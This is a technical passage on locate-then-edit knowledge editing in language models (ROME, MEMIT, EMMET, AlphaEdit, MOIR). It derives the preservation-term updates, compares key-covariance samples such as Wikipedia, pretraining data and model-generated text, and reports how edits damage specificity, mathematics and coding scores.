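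The first two rows fit the division between the safeguards. Other subjects with the same relation were almost unaffected, but the edited subject's other properties were badly damaged. On questions like the one about Hughes's profession, the correct answer was more probable than the new object 80.4% of the time before editing, 6.8% after a ROME edit, and 17.7% after a MEMIT edit. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't measure this damage because its prompts are all about other subjects.

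GPT-J was a weak test in one respect, because before editing it assigned the correct answers about the edited subjects an average probability of only 7%. For Llama 2 7B, the average was 42.4% before editing and fell to 15.2% with ROME and 8.9% with MEMIT, so the damage is not limited to facts whose correct answers had a low probability before the edit.

The researchers then tried some common ways to reduce overfitting. Editing facts in batches made little difference, because each fact still had only a few prompts. Adding paraphrases of the edited fact to MEMIT's search improved answers to paraphrased questions but made all four problems in the table worse. Adding other facts about the same subject reduced all four, which supports the idea that the loss contains too little about the subject's other properties. However, those added facts closely resembled the test questions about the subject,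 so the improvement on that test may overstate the benefit.

### A target based on the model's own reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference, has the model imitate how it behaves when it reads the new fact in its prompt, rather than pushing it toward certainty. They put a sentence such as "Imagine that Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia" before the prompt and run the unedited model on the combined text. They then search for a target that makes the model behave similarly without the added sentence.

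The new loss has three terms. One penalizes differences between the two runs at the subject's last token in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J). Another penalizes differences between the runs' next-token predictions. The third is the usual reward for making the new object more probable.

In GPT-J, this reduced the new object's probability on questions about the subject's other properties from 54.2% to 10.2% for ROME and from 33.5% to 20.0% for MEMIT. The edits still worked on their own prompts, but success on paraphrases fell from 99.3% to 96.3% for ROME and from 95.2% to 91.0% for MEMIT. In Llama 2 7B, the new object also appeared less often, but the correct answers recovered only slightly, to 18.7% with ROME and 10.9% with MEMIT, compared with 42.4% before editing.

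Zhang and colleagues did not vary the target probability on its own, so their results cannot show how much of the spillover comes from near-certainty. The closest evidence is that the method did about as well as ordinary ROME when they removed only the term that matches next-token predictions, which suggests that the push toward certainty contributes. The remedy also depends on the unedited model using the new fact when it appears in the prompt. If the model still gives its old answer, the search copies a poor example.

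## Changing the weights while penalizing changes to other outputs

Once an editor has a key k and a target z, it can calculate the new weights directly, without further training. The edited matrix should return z for this key, whereas the current one returns Wk. The difference, r = z − Wk, is called the residual (despite the name, it is a different thing from the residual stream). The editor has to add a matrix Δ to W such that

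Δk = r

Many matrices satisfy this equation. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so each row of Δ contains 6,400 numbers but has to satisfy only one equation. ROME and MEMIT use this freedom to keep the layer's other outputs close to what they were.

### The preservation term

Take a sample of n keys, k_1 to k_n, that reach the layer while the model reads ordinary text. The unedited layer returns Wk_i for one of these keys and the edited layer returns (W + Δ)k_i, so the edit moves the output by Δk_i. The squared lengths of these movements add up to

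Σ_i ‖Δk_i‖² = Σ_i tr(Δk_i k_iᵀΔᵀ) = n tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and C is the key covariance, the average of k_i k_iᵀ over the sample. Unlike a standard covariance, C is computed without first subtracting the average key. The preservation term tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is the average squared distance an output moves across the sample.

This expression depends on the individual keys only through C, so an editor that has C doesn't need training data, a list of facts or a record of the values the layer is supposed to store. For GPT-2 XL, C is a table of 6,400 by 6,400 numbers, about 41 million, regardless of how many keys were used to compute it. For ROME, Meng and colleagues computed C in advance from 100,000 keys drawn from Wikipedia and reused it for every edit.

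C summarizes how strongly the sampled keys point in each direction, on average, but doesn't record which subjects they came from. The penalty applies to the layer's output before later layers have used it, so a change of a given size gets the same penalty whether it reverses one of the model's answers or has no visible effect.

Each row of Δ changes one entry of the output, and the total penalty is the sum of the rows' penalties. The penalty for a row d, written as a column, is dᵀCd. An example with a single row is therefore enough to show how the methods work.

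### ROME's exact update

ROME minimizes tr(ΔCΔᵀ) among all the matrices that satisfy Δk = r. This is a standard problem, least squares with an equality constraint, and Lagrange multipliers solve it. At the minimum there has to be a vector m, with one multiplier for each row, such that

ΔC = mkᵀ

Multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of C gives Δ = mkᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying this by k has to produce r, so m = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Since C is symmetric, the result is

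Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. Bau and colleagues had to find their update to the image generator by numerical optimization because its layers are convolutional. In a transformer's MLP, the formula gives the update in one step.

Scaling C does not change the result, because doubling C halves C⁻¹ in both the numerator and the denominator. ROME's weight update therefore has no setting for how strongly to protect old outputs. The constraint determines how far the edited output moves, and C only affects how the change is divided among the entries of each row.

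For example, suppose that keys have two entries and W has one row. In the sample, the square of the first entry averages 4, the square of the second averages 1, and their product averages zero. C is then the matrix diag(4, 1), with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the subject's key be (1, 1), and let the edit have to raise the output by 1. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25, and

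Δ = (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.2, 0.8)

The two numbers add up to 1, so the output for the edited key rises by the full amount. The preservation penalty is 4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.8. An equal split, (0.5, 0.5), would raise the output by the same amount with a penalty of 1.25, because it puts more of the change on the entry that is usually large. Putting the whole change on the second entry would give a penalty of 1. ROME still puts a little on the first entry because the penalty grows with the square of each change, so small changes add little to it.

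### How far other keys move

The same formula gives the effect of a ROME edit on any other key k′:

Δk′ = r (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

In the example, the output for the key (1, 0) rises by 0.2 and the output for (0, 1) rises by 0.8. The edit was not meant to change the output for (0, 1), but that output rises four-fifths as much as the output for the edited key. ROME puts most of the change on the second entry because that entry is usually small in the sample, so text that depends on it is the least protected.

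If the square of the second entry averaged 0.01 instead of 1, ROME's update would be about (0.002, 0.998). The preservation cost would fall from 0.8 to 0.01, although the output for (0, 1) would now move by almost as much as the edited one. A low cost means that outputs move little on average over the sample, but the output for a fact whose key lies mostly in a direction that is rare in the sample can still change a lot.

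For most keys, the formula predicts little change in the output. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) explains why by "whitening" the keys, which means rescaling them so that every direction is equally common in the sample. The quantity kᵀC⁻¹k′ is then the dot product of two whitened keys, which the paper argues should be close to zero when the keys belong to unrelated subjects.

ROME's preservation penalty, the mean squared movement of the sampled outputs, is exactly ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Across the sampled keys, kᵀC⁻¹k averages the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If the edited key has this average value, the root-mean-square movement of a sampled output is ‖r‖/√6400, or one-eightieth of the change at the edited key. This average may not apply to subjects that resemble the edited one, such as the other linebackers in CounterFact's specificity test, because they are not a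 random sample.

### MEMIT's compromise

An exact update becomes harder to justify when there are thousands of facts, since every additional constraint reduces the freedom to protect other outputs. MEMIT therefore replaces the constraints with a second penalty. With the new keys as the columns of K and their residuals as the columns of R, it minimizes

‖ΔK − R‖² + λ tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

The first part is the total squared error on the new facts. The second is the preservation term, multiplied by a number λ, the preservation weight. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

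(ΔK − R)Kᵀ + λΔC = 0

Collecting the terms that contain Δ gives Δ(λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and therefore

Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The factor RKᵀ is the sum of each residual times its key, which is how Kohonen's memory would store the new pairs. The inverse corrects for overlap among the new keys, through KKᵀ, and between new and old keys, through λC.

The table applies both methods to the same example, with C = diag(4, 1), the key (1, 1) and a residual of 1.

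| Update | Δ | Share of the residual delivered | Movement of the unedited key (0, 1) | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.20, 0.80) | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.1 | (0.19, 0.74) | 93% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | (0.11, 0.44) | 56% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10 | (0.02, 0.09) | 11% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In every row, the second number in Δ is four times the first before rounding. For one fact in one layer, MEMIT makes ROME's change and scales it down. *MetaKE* derives the general rule, which in the present notation is

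share delivered = ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ

With λ = 1, ρ is 1.25 and the share is 1.25/2.25, or 56%. The preservation penalty grows with the square of the share, so the last part of an edit adds the most to it. Stopping at 93% instead of 100% lowers the penalty by 14%. A partial edit can still change the model's answer, because the search for z usually pushes the new object's probability close to 1. MEMIT also updates several layers in turn, so later layers can supply some of what an earlier one leaves out.

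The share of the residual that a layer delivers depends on the subject's key, so it varies between facts even when λ is the same. *MetaKE* also defines ρ for AlphaEdit, a 2025 editor that replaces the preservation penalty with a projection. In a sample of 500 edits, the 95th percentile of ρ was 48.9 times the 5th percentile on zsRE, and about four to five times on CounterFact. If the 5th percentile on zsRE were 0.2, a single layer would deliver 17% of the residual for a fact at that percentile and 91% for a fact at the 95th.

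The effect on finished edits appears to be much smaller. *MetaKE* also took 2,000 zsRE edits made with AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL and compared the 20% with the highest ρ to the 20% with the lowest. The two groups' efficacy differed by at most 1.1 percentage points at each of seven strengths of the divergence penalty used in choosing the target. The test didn't use MEMIT, but it suggests that an editor can deliver quite different shares of the residual and still produce the right answer about equally often.

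### What the preservation weight means

Each new fact has a weight of one in MEMIT's objective, while λ multiplies an average over old keys. Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J, so old knowledge counts as much as 15,000 average keys. They estimated C from 100,000 keys for GPT-J, and for GPT-NeoX they used 50,000 keys and a λ of 20,000. A larger sample would make the estimate of C more accurate but would not give old knowledge more weight.

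The balance between preserving old outputs and storing new facts depends on the number of edits. The ratio of the old term's weight to the new term's is 15,000 to 1 for a single fact and 3 to 2 for a batch of 10,000. How much this matters depends on whether the new keys share directions. If eight facts in the example had the key (1, 1) and all called for an increase of 1, MEMIT with λ = 1 would deliver 91% of that increase, compared with 56% for one fact. The output for the unedited key (0, 1) would move by 0.73 instead of 0.44.

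Two edits to the same subject share a key, so they can also conflict. If one requires the output to increase by 1 and the other requires it to decrease by 1, RKᵀ is zero and MEMIT leaves the weights unchanged. More generally, MEMIT moves the output toward the average of the two targets, which may not produce either answer.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the model. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 entries, so kᵀC⁻¹k averages 16,384 over the sample. For a key with that value, λ = 15,000 gives a ρ of about 1.1, and one layer produces 52% of the residual assigned to it. So λ = 15,000 gives moderate protection despite its size. The value of kᵀC⁻¹k for an individual subject's key can be well above or below the average.

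When Meng and colleagues raised λ in an ablation for the MEMIT paper, specificity and fluency rose steadily, while efficacy and generalization fell. The formula predicts this trade-off, because a larger λ applies less of each edit and disturbs other keys less. The overall score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

That optimum depends on the score used, which leaves out fluency and general abilities such as mathematics and coding. Someone who cared more about avoiding damage to the model than about making every edit succeed would choose a higher λ. The best value should also depend on the number of facts in the batch, so there is no reason to expect 10,000 to be best for every batch size.

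### Does the original matrix have to be optimal?

Meng and colleagues derived both formulas slightly differently, by assuming that training had already made W a least-squares memory for some old keys k_i and values v_i. They wrote the equation that such a memory satisfies for both the original and the edited matrix, then subtracted one from the other to eliminate the unknown values. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption when it restates MEMIT's derivation.

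Expanding the error of the edited matrix on the old pairs shows what the assumption does:

Σ_i ‖(W + Δ)k_i − v_i‖² = Σ_i ‖Wk_i − v_i‖² + 2 Σ_i (Wk_i − v_i)·(Δk_i) + Σ_i ‖Δk_i‖²

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on Δ, and the last is n times the preservation term. The middle sum is zero for every Δ only if W is already optimal. Otherwise, the best update would also correct some of the errors that training left.

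If the assumption is false, the formulas don't minimize the error that the derivation started from. For example, suppose the only old key is 1, its value should be 1, and W is 0.9. With no new facts to add, setting Δ to 0.1 minimizes the error, but MEMIT's formula gives Δ = 0.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the values v_i are unknown. Training adjusts W together with all the model's other weights to predict the next token, not to match a list of values, so there is little reason to expect W to be exactly optimal for any particular list. If v_i instead means whatever the layer currently returns, then Wk_i − v_i is always zero and every matrix, even a random one, is optimal.

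The assumption that the trained matrix is a least-squares optimum is also unnecessary. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) starts, as this section does, by penalizing the difference between the layer's outputs before and after the edit. The middle sum never appears, and the same two formulas follow for any W. Successful edits are therefore no evidence that the trained matrix is such an optimum. The direct version also makes it clear that the methods preserve the layer's current outputs, including those behind wrong answers.

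### Exact edits in batches

Gupta and colleagues describe ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which balances preserving old outputs against memorizing new ones. ROME imposes the new fact as a constraint, while MEMIT minimizes the error on it. MEMIT also divides its edits among several layers, so comparisons between the methods usually mix the effects of both differences. To isolate the first difference, the researchers restricted both methods to one layer and made 1,000 CounterFact edits, one fact at a time. They used a later, more stable version of ROME.

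| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.90 | 75.31 | 89.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.85 | 75.21 | 89.51 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.25 | 81.94 | 92.34 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.05 | 82.06 | 92.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 96.70 | 80.79 | 91.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.70 | 82.83 | 90.86 |

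On the first two models, exact and approximate updates performed almost the same. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT generalized less well and had higher specificity, as expected from an update that delivers less of the residual. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on GPT-J when they made only a few edits, and attributed ROME's better generalization to its exact constraint. The nearly equal results on GPT-J in the table suggest that part of that earlier gap came from how MEMIT divides edits among layers.

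Gupta and colleagues then extended the exact version to batches, in a method they called EMMET. It minimizes the preservation term subject to ΔK = R, so that every new key should return exactly its target. Lagrange multipliers again give the solution:

Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact, K is a single column and this reduces to ROME's formula. With several, the method must invert KᵀC⁻¹K, a matrix with one row and one column per fact. This matrix has no inverse if any key is a linear combination of the others, so two edits can't share the same key. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking for such keys and removing the facts that cause the problem.

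Keys that are merely similar also cause problems. In the two-entry example, suppose an edit must raise the output for (1, 1) by 1 and a second constraint keeps the output for (1, 0.9) unchanged. The only Δ that does both is (−9, 10). Its preservation penalty is 424, compared with 0.8 for the first edit alone, and it changes the output for (0, 1) by 10. In practice, Gupta and colleagues found that KᵀC⁻¹K was often so close to non-invertible that the calculation became unstable. They fixed this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry.

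With that adjustment, EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Its scores were almost identical to MEMIT's when both methods edited a single layer, though MEMIT was slightly better on Llama 2 7B. EMMET was slightly better on that model when both divided the edits among several layers. The results on zsRE were similar.

The adjustment also means that EMMET's constraints are no longer exact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use an algebraic identity that makes the connection clear. For any positive number ε,

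(KᵀC⁻¹K + εI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹ = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + εC)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When both sides are multiplied by R, the left side is EMMET with ε added to the diagonal, and the right side is MEMIT with λ = ε. In the example with the keys (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), both methods give a Δ of about (0.01, 0.51) when ε is 0.1. This raises the first output by 0.52 instead of 1, and the second by 0.47 instead of 0.

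The identity shows that as λ approaches zero, MEMIT's update approaches EMMET's exact one, or ROME's if there is only one fact. As λ grows without limit, the update can use only directions that are missing from the sampled keys, which is the idea behind AlphaEdit. If the sample covers every direction, the update shrinks to zero. The identity also reduces computation for small batches. Once C⁻¹ is available, editing 100 facts in GPT-J requires inverting a 100-by-100 matrix instead of a 16,384-by-16,384 one.

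Two of Gupta and colleagues' results confirm that their constraints were approximate. First, their largest batch had 10,000 keys, but a key in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 entries, so the keys cannot all be linearly independent and the exact formula has no solution without the adjustment. Second, when they varied the weight on EMMET's preservation term, EMMET reached the same best score as MEMIT, but at a higher weight. They attributed this to EMMET's stronger constraints. If the constraints were exact, though, changing the weight would have no effect, because it would cancel, just as the scale of C does in ROME. According to the identity, EMMET with 0.1 on the diagonal is MEMIT with a tenth of the preservation weight, so it should need a higher setting to reach the same result.

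Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact constraints would do less damage to a model's general ability. They tested both methods on Llama 2 7B with four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, and found similar deterioration after batches of 256 edits. They suggested that exactness brings no benefit because the key is only an average over several contexts. That may explain the close results for single edits, where ROME's constraint was exact. For batches, a simpler explanation is that both methods were solving the same approximate problem with different preservation weights.

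## Which text stands in for the knowledge to be preserved

The formulas for ROME and MEMIT protect existing knowledge only through C, the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys, so the text that supplies those keys determines what gets protected. That text is ordinary Wikipedia prose rather than a list of known facts, and every token in it supplies a key, including "the", "of" and the commas.

### What the sample contains

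To build C, a program picks random Wikipedia articles, runs their text through the model, and collects the vector that enters W at each token. Only a small share of these tokens are the last token of a subject's name, the position where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues justify this procedure by assuming that the keys a layer has memorized resemble a random sample of its inputs. If so, a fact's weight in C is proportional to how often similar keys occur in running text.

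The MEMIT paper mentions "100,000 samples of Wikitext", while *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 44 million keys per layer. Both figures can be right if each sample is an article averaging about 440 tokens. The Wikipedia baseline in *Moir* supports this reading, because its 100,000 articles contain about 54.8 million tokens. The stated number for ROME is 100,000 individual keys.

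MEMIT's preservation weight λ multiplies an average, so each token counts for less in a larger sample. When λ is 15,000 and the sample has 44 million keys, one token of old text has about 1/2,900 of the weight of one new fact.

### What an average leaves out

These weights give a rarely mentioned subject very little protection of its own. In the worst case, an old subject has the same key as the edited one, and no other key in the sample overlaps with it. If the old key makes up a fraction f of the sample, MEMIT's formula moves the old subject's output by 1/(1 + λf) of the requested change.

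| Occurrences of the old key among 44 million | Total weight, λf | Share of the change that reaches the old output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |
| 2,900 | 1 | 50% |
| 440,000 | 150 | 0.7% |

Real keys overlap, so the penalty on changing the outputs for more common keys also helps protect rare subjects whose keys point in similar directions. The keys of other towers may give the Space Needle some protection, even if the sampled articles never mention it. The amount of protection depends on how closely the keys align.

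Averaging also hides how unevenly an edit changes the old outputs. Suppose half of the sampled keys are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1). C is then the identity matrix, as it would be if half the keys were (√2, 0) and half were (0, √2). The change Δ = (1, 1) has a penalty of 2 in both cases, but it changes one output by 2 and does not change the other with the first set of keys, while it changes both outputs by about 1.4 with the second. An editor that uses only C cannot distinguish these cases, even if the model can tolerate a change of 1.4 but not one of 2.

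One possible remedy is to put more weight on the parts of the layer's output that most affect the model's predictions. *Moir* proves that this makes no difference to exact edits. Let G be a matrix of such weights, so that the penalty becomes tr(GΔCΔᵀ). At the minimum, GΔC = MKᵀ, where M contains the Lagrange multipliers, and therefore

Δ = (G⁻¹M)KᵀC⁻¹

The constraint ΔK = R determines G⁻¹M, so Δ is the same for every invertible G. This holds only if G is the same for all tokens. Weighting some tokens more than others or choosing a different text changes C, and therefore changes the edit.

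### How many keys are enough

Computing C for GPT-J takes about six hours per layer on a single GPU, or 36 hours for the six layers that MEMIT edits. Gupta and colleagues investigated how much of this computation is necessary.

MEMIT has to invert λC + KKᵀ, where C is computed from sampled keys and K contains the edited keys. Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, and each independent key adds a penalty in one more direction. With fewer than 6,400 independent keys, at least one direction has no penalty and the matrix has no inverse. GPT-J needs 16,384 independent keys. The edited keys count toward the total, so a single MEMIT edit needs one fewer sampled key. ROME inverts C itself, so it needs the full number of sampled keys.

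The table shows MEMIT's overall scores on CounterFact for batches of 1,024 edits, with samples of different sizes. The minimum sample size is the number of entries in a key.

| Sampled keys | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 73.3 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Twice the minimum | 84.0 | 88.2 | 70.4 |
| Three times | 83.9 | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| Four times | 83.7 | 88.9 | 77.6 |
| About 44 million | 82.3 | 88.7 | 78.3 |

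At the minimum, single edits to GPT-J failed completely. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were all about 50%, the same as guessing between the old and new objects.

An invertible C can still give a bad edit. Suppose the keys have two entries, the sample consists of (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), and ROME has to raise the output for the key (0, 1) by 1. The formula gives Δ = (−0.95, 1). This changes the sampled outputs by only 0.05 and −0.05, so the edit looks almost harmless. But the output for (1, −1), which is not in the sample, falls by 1.95. If the sample includes (1, −1), Δ becomes (−0.3, 1) and that output falls by 1.3. A larger sample makes it less likely that a direction seems unused only because few sampled keys point that way.

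Twice the minimum was enough for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to match the overall scores in the table, but Llama 2 7B needed about four times. Its matrix sometimes had no inverse even with more keys than the minimum, apparently because the sampled keys were so similar to one another. For batches of fewer than ten edits, Gupta and colleagues fixed this with a small regularization term. They recommend ten times the minimum as a general rule.

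Smaller samples cause some loss of protection that the overall scores don't make clear. On GPT-2 XL, the smaller samples had higher overall scores than the full one because more edits succeeded, but specificity fell from 70.4% with the full sample to 67.6% at twice the minimum. For single edits to GPT-J, specificity fell further, from 80.3% to 67.8%, and was only 74.9% at ten times the minimum. The paper lists an overall score of 86.27 for these edits with the full sample, which makes the smaller samples look equally good, but recomputing the score from its three components gives 90.9, compared with 85.5 at twice the minimum and 88.7 at ten times.

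Some of the paper's percentages also need correcting. Twice the minimum is 12,800 keys for GPT-2 XL, or 0.029% of 44 million, rather than 0.02%. The same multiple is 0.074% for GPT-J. Ten times the minimum is 0.37% for GPT-J, so the abstract's figure of less than 0.3% does not cover the recommended setting on that model. The saving is still very large, and the ambiguity about "100,000 samples" matters less because even 100,000 individual keys would be about 16 times the minimum for GPT-2 XL and six times for GPT-J.

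Gupta and colleagues did not test sequential editing or general abilities such as mathematics and coding. They found that a small sample of Wikipedia can do nearly as well as a large one on edit scores, but they did not show that Wikipedia is the right text to sample.

### Wikipedia compared with a model's own training data

*Moir* tests how the choice of text affects general ability. It argues that code and mathematical working produce keys in directions that are rare in encyclopedic prose. A C computed from Wikipedia gives those directions almost no weight, so edits can freely change how the layer responds to them. Adding more Wikipedia articles would not help, because the average would stay about the same.

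The most direct test uses OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model whose pretraining data is public. The researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one MEMIT batch and varied only the text used to compute C. They measured the damage with several benchmarks, including GSM8K (school math problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks, checked by running the code) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

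| Text behind C | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 77.3% | 39.0% | 59.2% |
| Wikipedia, the usual sample | 35.2% | 14.0% | 52.7% |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma collection | 37.8% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| OLMo-2's pretraining mix | 48.5% | 23.8% | 55.2% |

With the usual Wikipedia sample, the model lost more than half of its ability in mathematics and code, but only about a tenth of its MMLU score. The pretraining mix reduced the damage considerably, though the model still lost more than a third of its GSM8K score. It also made the edits slightly less effective. Efficacy, here the share of the new object's tokens that the model ranks first, was 78.7%, compared with 82.9% for Wikipedia.

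The benefit of the pretraining mix for code cannot come mainly from including code in the sample. The Dolma row uses only the Wikipedia articles from Dolma, a collection of training text for language models. These articles are encyclopedic prose, like the usual Wikipedia sample, but switching to them gave 9.2 of the 9.8 points that the pretraining mix gained on HumanEval. The model solved 23 tasks with the usual sample, 38 with Dolma's Wikipedia and 39 with the pretraining mix. The evidence that including mathematics in the sample helps with mathematics is stronger, because Dolma's Wikipedia gave only 2.6 of the 13.3 points gained on GSM8K.

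Mathematical text makes up only 0.6% of the mix and code 2.1%, while 95.4% is web text. The researchers collected 100,000 keys from each of the mix's five components and averaged them in these proportions. These 500,000 keys did better than 54.8 million from Wikipedia, so the kind of text mattered much more than the amount.

### Sampling text from the model itself

Developers rarely publish their training data, so most editors cannot copy the OLMo-2 experiment. Instruction tuning may also change which keys a model uses, in ways its pretraining data does not reflect. *Moir* therefore proposes computing C from text the model generates, a method it calls MOIR.

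1. Pick one token at random from the model's vocabulary, with equal probability for each.
2. Let the model continue from that token for up to 256 tokens, sampling from its full probability distribution.
3. Repeat this until there are 100,000 texts, without filtering out any of them.
4. Run the texts through the model and average kkᵀ over all their tokens, for each layer to be edited.

This produces 17 to 25 million tokens, depending on the model. Generating them takes about two hours, and computing C takes another 15 minutes on one GPU. This matrix replaces the usual one in MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which uses C to choose which directions an edit may change.

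The random token makes the generated text more varied. When OLMo-2 started from only its beginning-of-text marker, more than 52% of the samples opened with the marker for an assistant's turn in a chat, and many of these continued with a worked mathematics problem or a refusal. With a random first token, no opening accounted for more than 0.66% of the samples, and the text included database queries, French prose, sports reports and proofs.

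Longer random openings worked less well, possibly because a string of unrelated tokens pushes the model toward text it would not normally write. One random token scored 1.093 on a combined measure of editing and general ability, compared with 1.049 for four random tokens and 1.006 for the marker alone.

The researchers checked whether MOIR's generated text resembles what the model learned after pretraining by comparing how predictable different documents were to the model. By this measure, MOIR's text was closer to the instruction-tuning data than Wikipedia, web text or mathematics was. This is only indirect evidence about C, because equally predictable documents can produce very different keys.

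The editing results do not show a clear advantage for MOIR over pretraining data either. After the same 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, MOIR scored 48.3% on GSM8K and 26.8% on HumanEval, compared with 48.5% and 23.8% for the pretraining mix. After 5,000 edits, the mix was slightly ahead on GSM8K and MOIR on HumanEval, but no score was above about 5%. MOIR's main advantage is that it does not require access to the training data.

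### How much the new sample protects

In the best-known result, Qwen3-8B scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it scored 79.9% with the MOIR sample and 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample. The next table compares the two samples in other experiments. "Sequence" means the researchers applied the edits one at a time.

| Model | Edits | GSM8K, Wikipedia | GSM8K, MOIR | Efficacy, Wikipedia | Efficacy, MOIR |
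|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,000, MEMIT, batch | 4.0% | 37.5% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000, MEMIT, batch | 31.9% | 68.9% | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000, MEMIT, sequence | 74.1% | 86.3% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10,000, AlphaEdit, batch | 76.1% | 76.3% | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000, AlphaEdit, batch | 74.4% | 70.8% | 45.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000, AlphaEdit, batch | 2.6% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 47.4% |
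| Qwen3-8B | 5,000, AlphaEdit, sequence | 0.2% | 56.5% | 81.4% | 85.3% |

With AlphaEdit, only Qwen3 benefits much from using MOIR instead of Wikipedia. In the batches of 10,000, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 kept more than 90% of their GSM8K scores with either sample, but most of their edits failed. When the researchers applied 5,000 edits in sequence, most took hold on both models, and the GSM8K scores with the two samples still differed by less than three points. On Qwen3, fewer batch edits took hold with MOIR than with Wikipedia, so some of the apparent protection may come from weaker editing. That cannot explain the whole difference, because after 5,000 sequential edits, efficacy was higher with MOIR and Qwen3 was far better at mathematics.

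With MEMIT, the new sample delays the damage but does not prevent it. Llama 3.1 still scored 37.5% on GSM8K after a batch of 2,000 edits, but 11.3% after 3,000 and 0.1% after 5,000. With the Wikipedia sample, its score was already zero after 3,000.

Sequential MEMIT edits can cause a much earlier collapse even when, as in these experiments, the penalty also covers the keys of previous edits. With C from Wikipedia, OLMo-2 scored 75.9% on GSM8K after 100 edits and 0.4% after 200. Llama 3.1 collapsed within about 200 edits, and by 500 its efficacy was also zero. *Moir* describes such a collapse in all three models, but its own results show Qwen3 at 74.1% after 5,000 edits.

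OLMo-2 got worse in this setting even with MOIR. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, was 83.3% before editing. After 1,000 sequential edits, it fell to 51.1% with MOIR and 45.8% with Wikipedia.

Improving protection for mathematics and code can also weaken protection for facts. After 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, specificity was lower with MOIR on all three models: 45.1% instead of 60.5% on OLMo-2, 43.3% instead of 53.6% on Llama 3.1, and 36.9% instead of 57.3% on Qwen3. Specificity here measures how often the model's top choice is still the correct answer about a similar subject, a stricter test than CounterFact's usual comparison of two words.

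A likely reason for MOIR's lower specificity is that Wikipedia is full of people and places like those in CounterFact, while MOIR's sample gives more weight to other kinds of text. Stronger edits could also lower specificity, but they don't seem to explain the result on Llama 3.1, where MOIR's efficacy was lower too (78.4% compared with 82.9%). The paper calls MOIR "a strict improvement on average" over Wikipedia in editing quality, which does not fit these specificity scores.

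The experiments cover two editors and three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger and base models remain untested. The method also depends on the model producing varied text. If heavy reinforcement learning has narrowed what a model writes, its samples may miss rare abilities. *Moir* acknowledges that a better external mixture might close part of the gap with Wikipedia. It does not test Wikipedia mixed with substantial amounts of code and mathematics, which might protect those abilities with less loss of specificity.

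## Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT divides each edit among the critical layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Each layer has its own W, keys and C, so MEMIT solves a separate least-squares problem for each.

### Why several layers can share an edit

Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the state at the subject's last token after layer L is a sum:

h^L = h^0 + Σ_(l≤L) a^l + Σ_(l≤L) m^l

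Here h^0 is the token's starting vector, and a^l and m^l are the attention and MLP outputs of layer l. To move h^L by δ, an editor can add all of δ to one MLP's output or split it among several. The result is the same as long as the additions do not change the outputs of the layers in between.

Meng and colleagues divided the change among several layers because earlier work on fine-tuning had found that edits are more robust when the weights change less. If six similar layers each supply a sixth of δ, each matrix changes by only a sixth as much as a single edited matrix would. The preservation penalty grows with the square of the change, so it falls to 1/36 in each layer, or 1/6 across all six.

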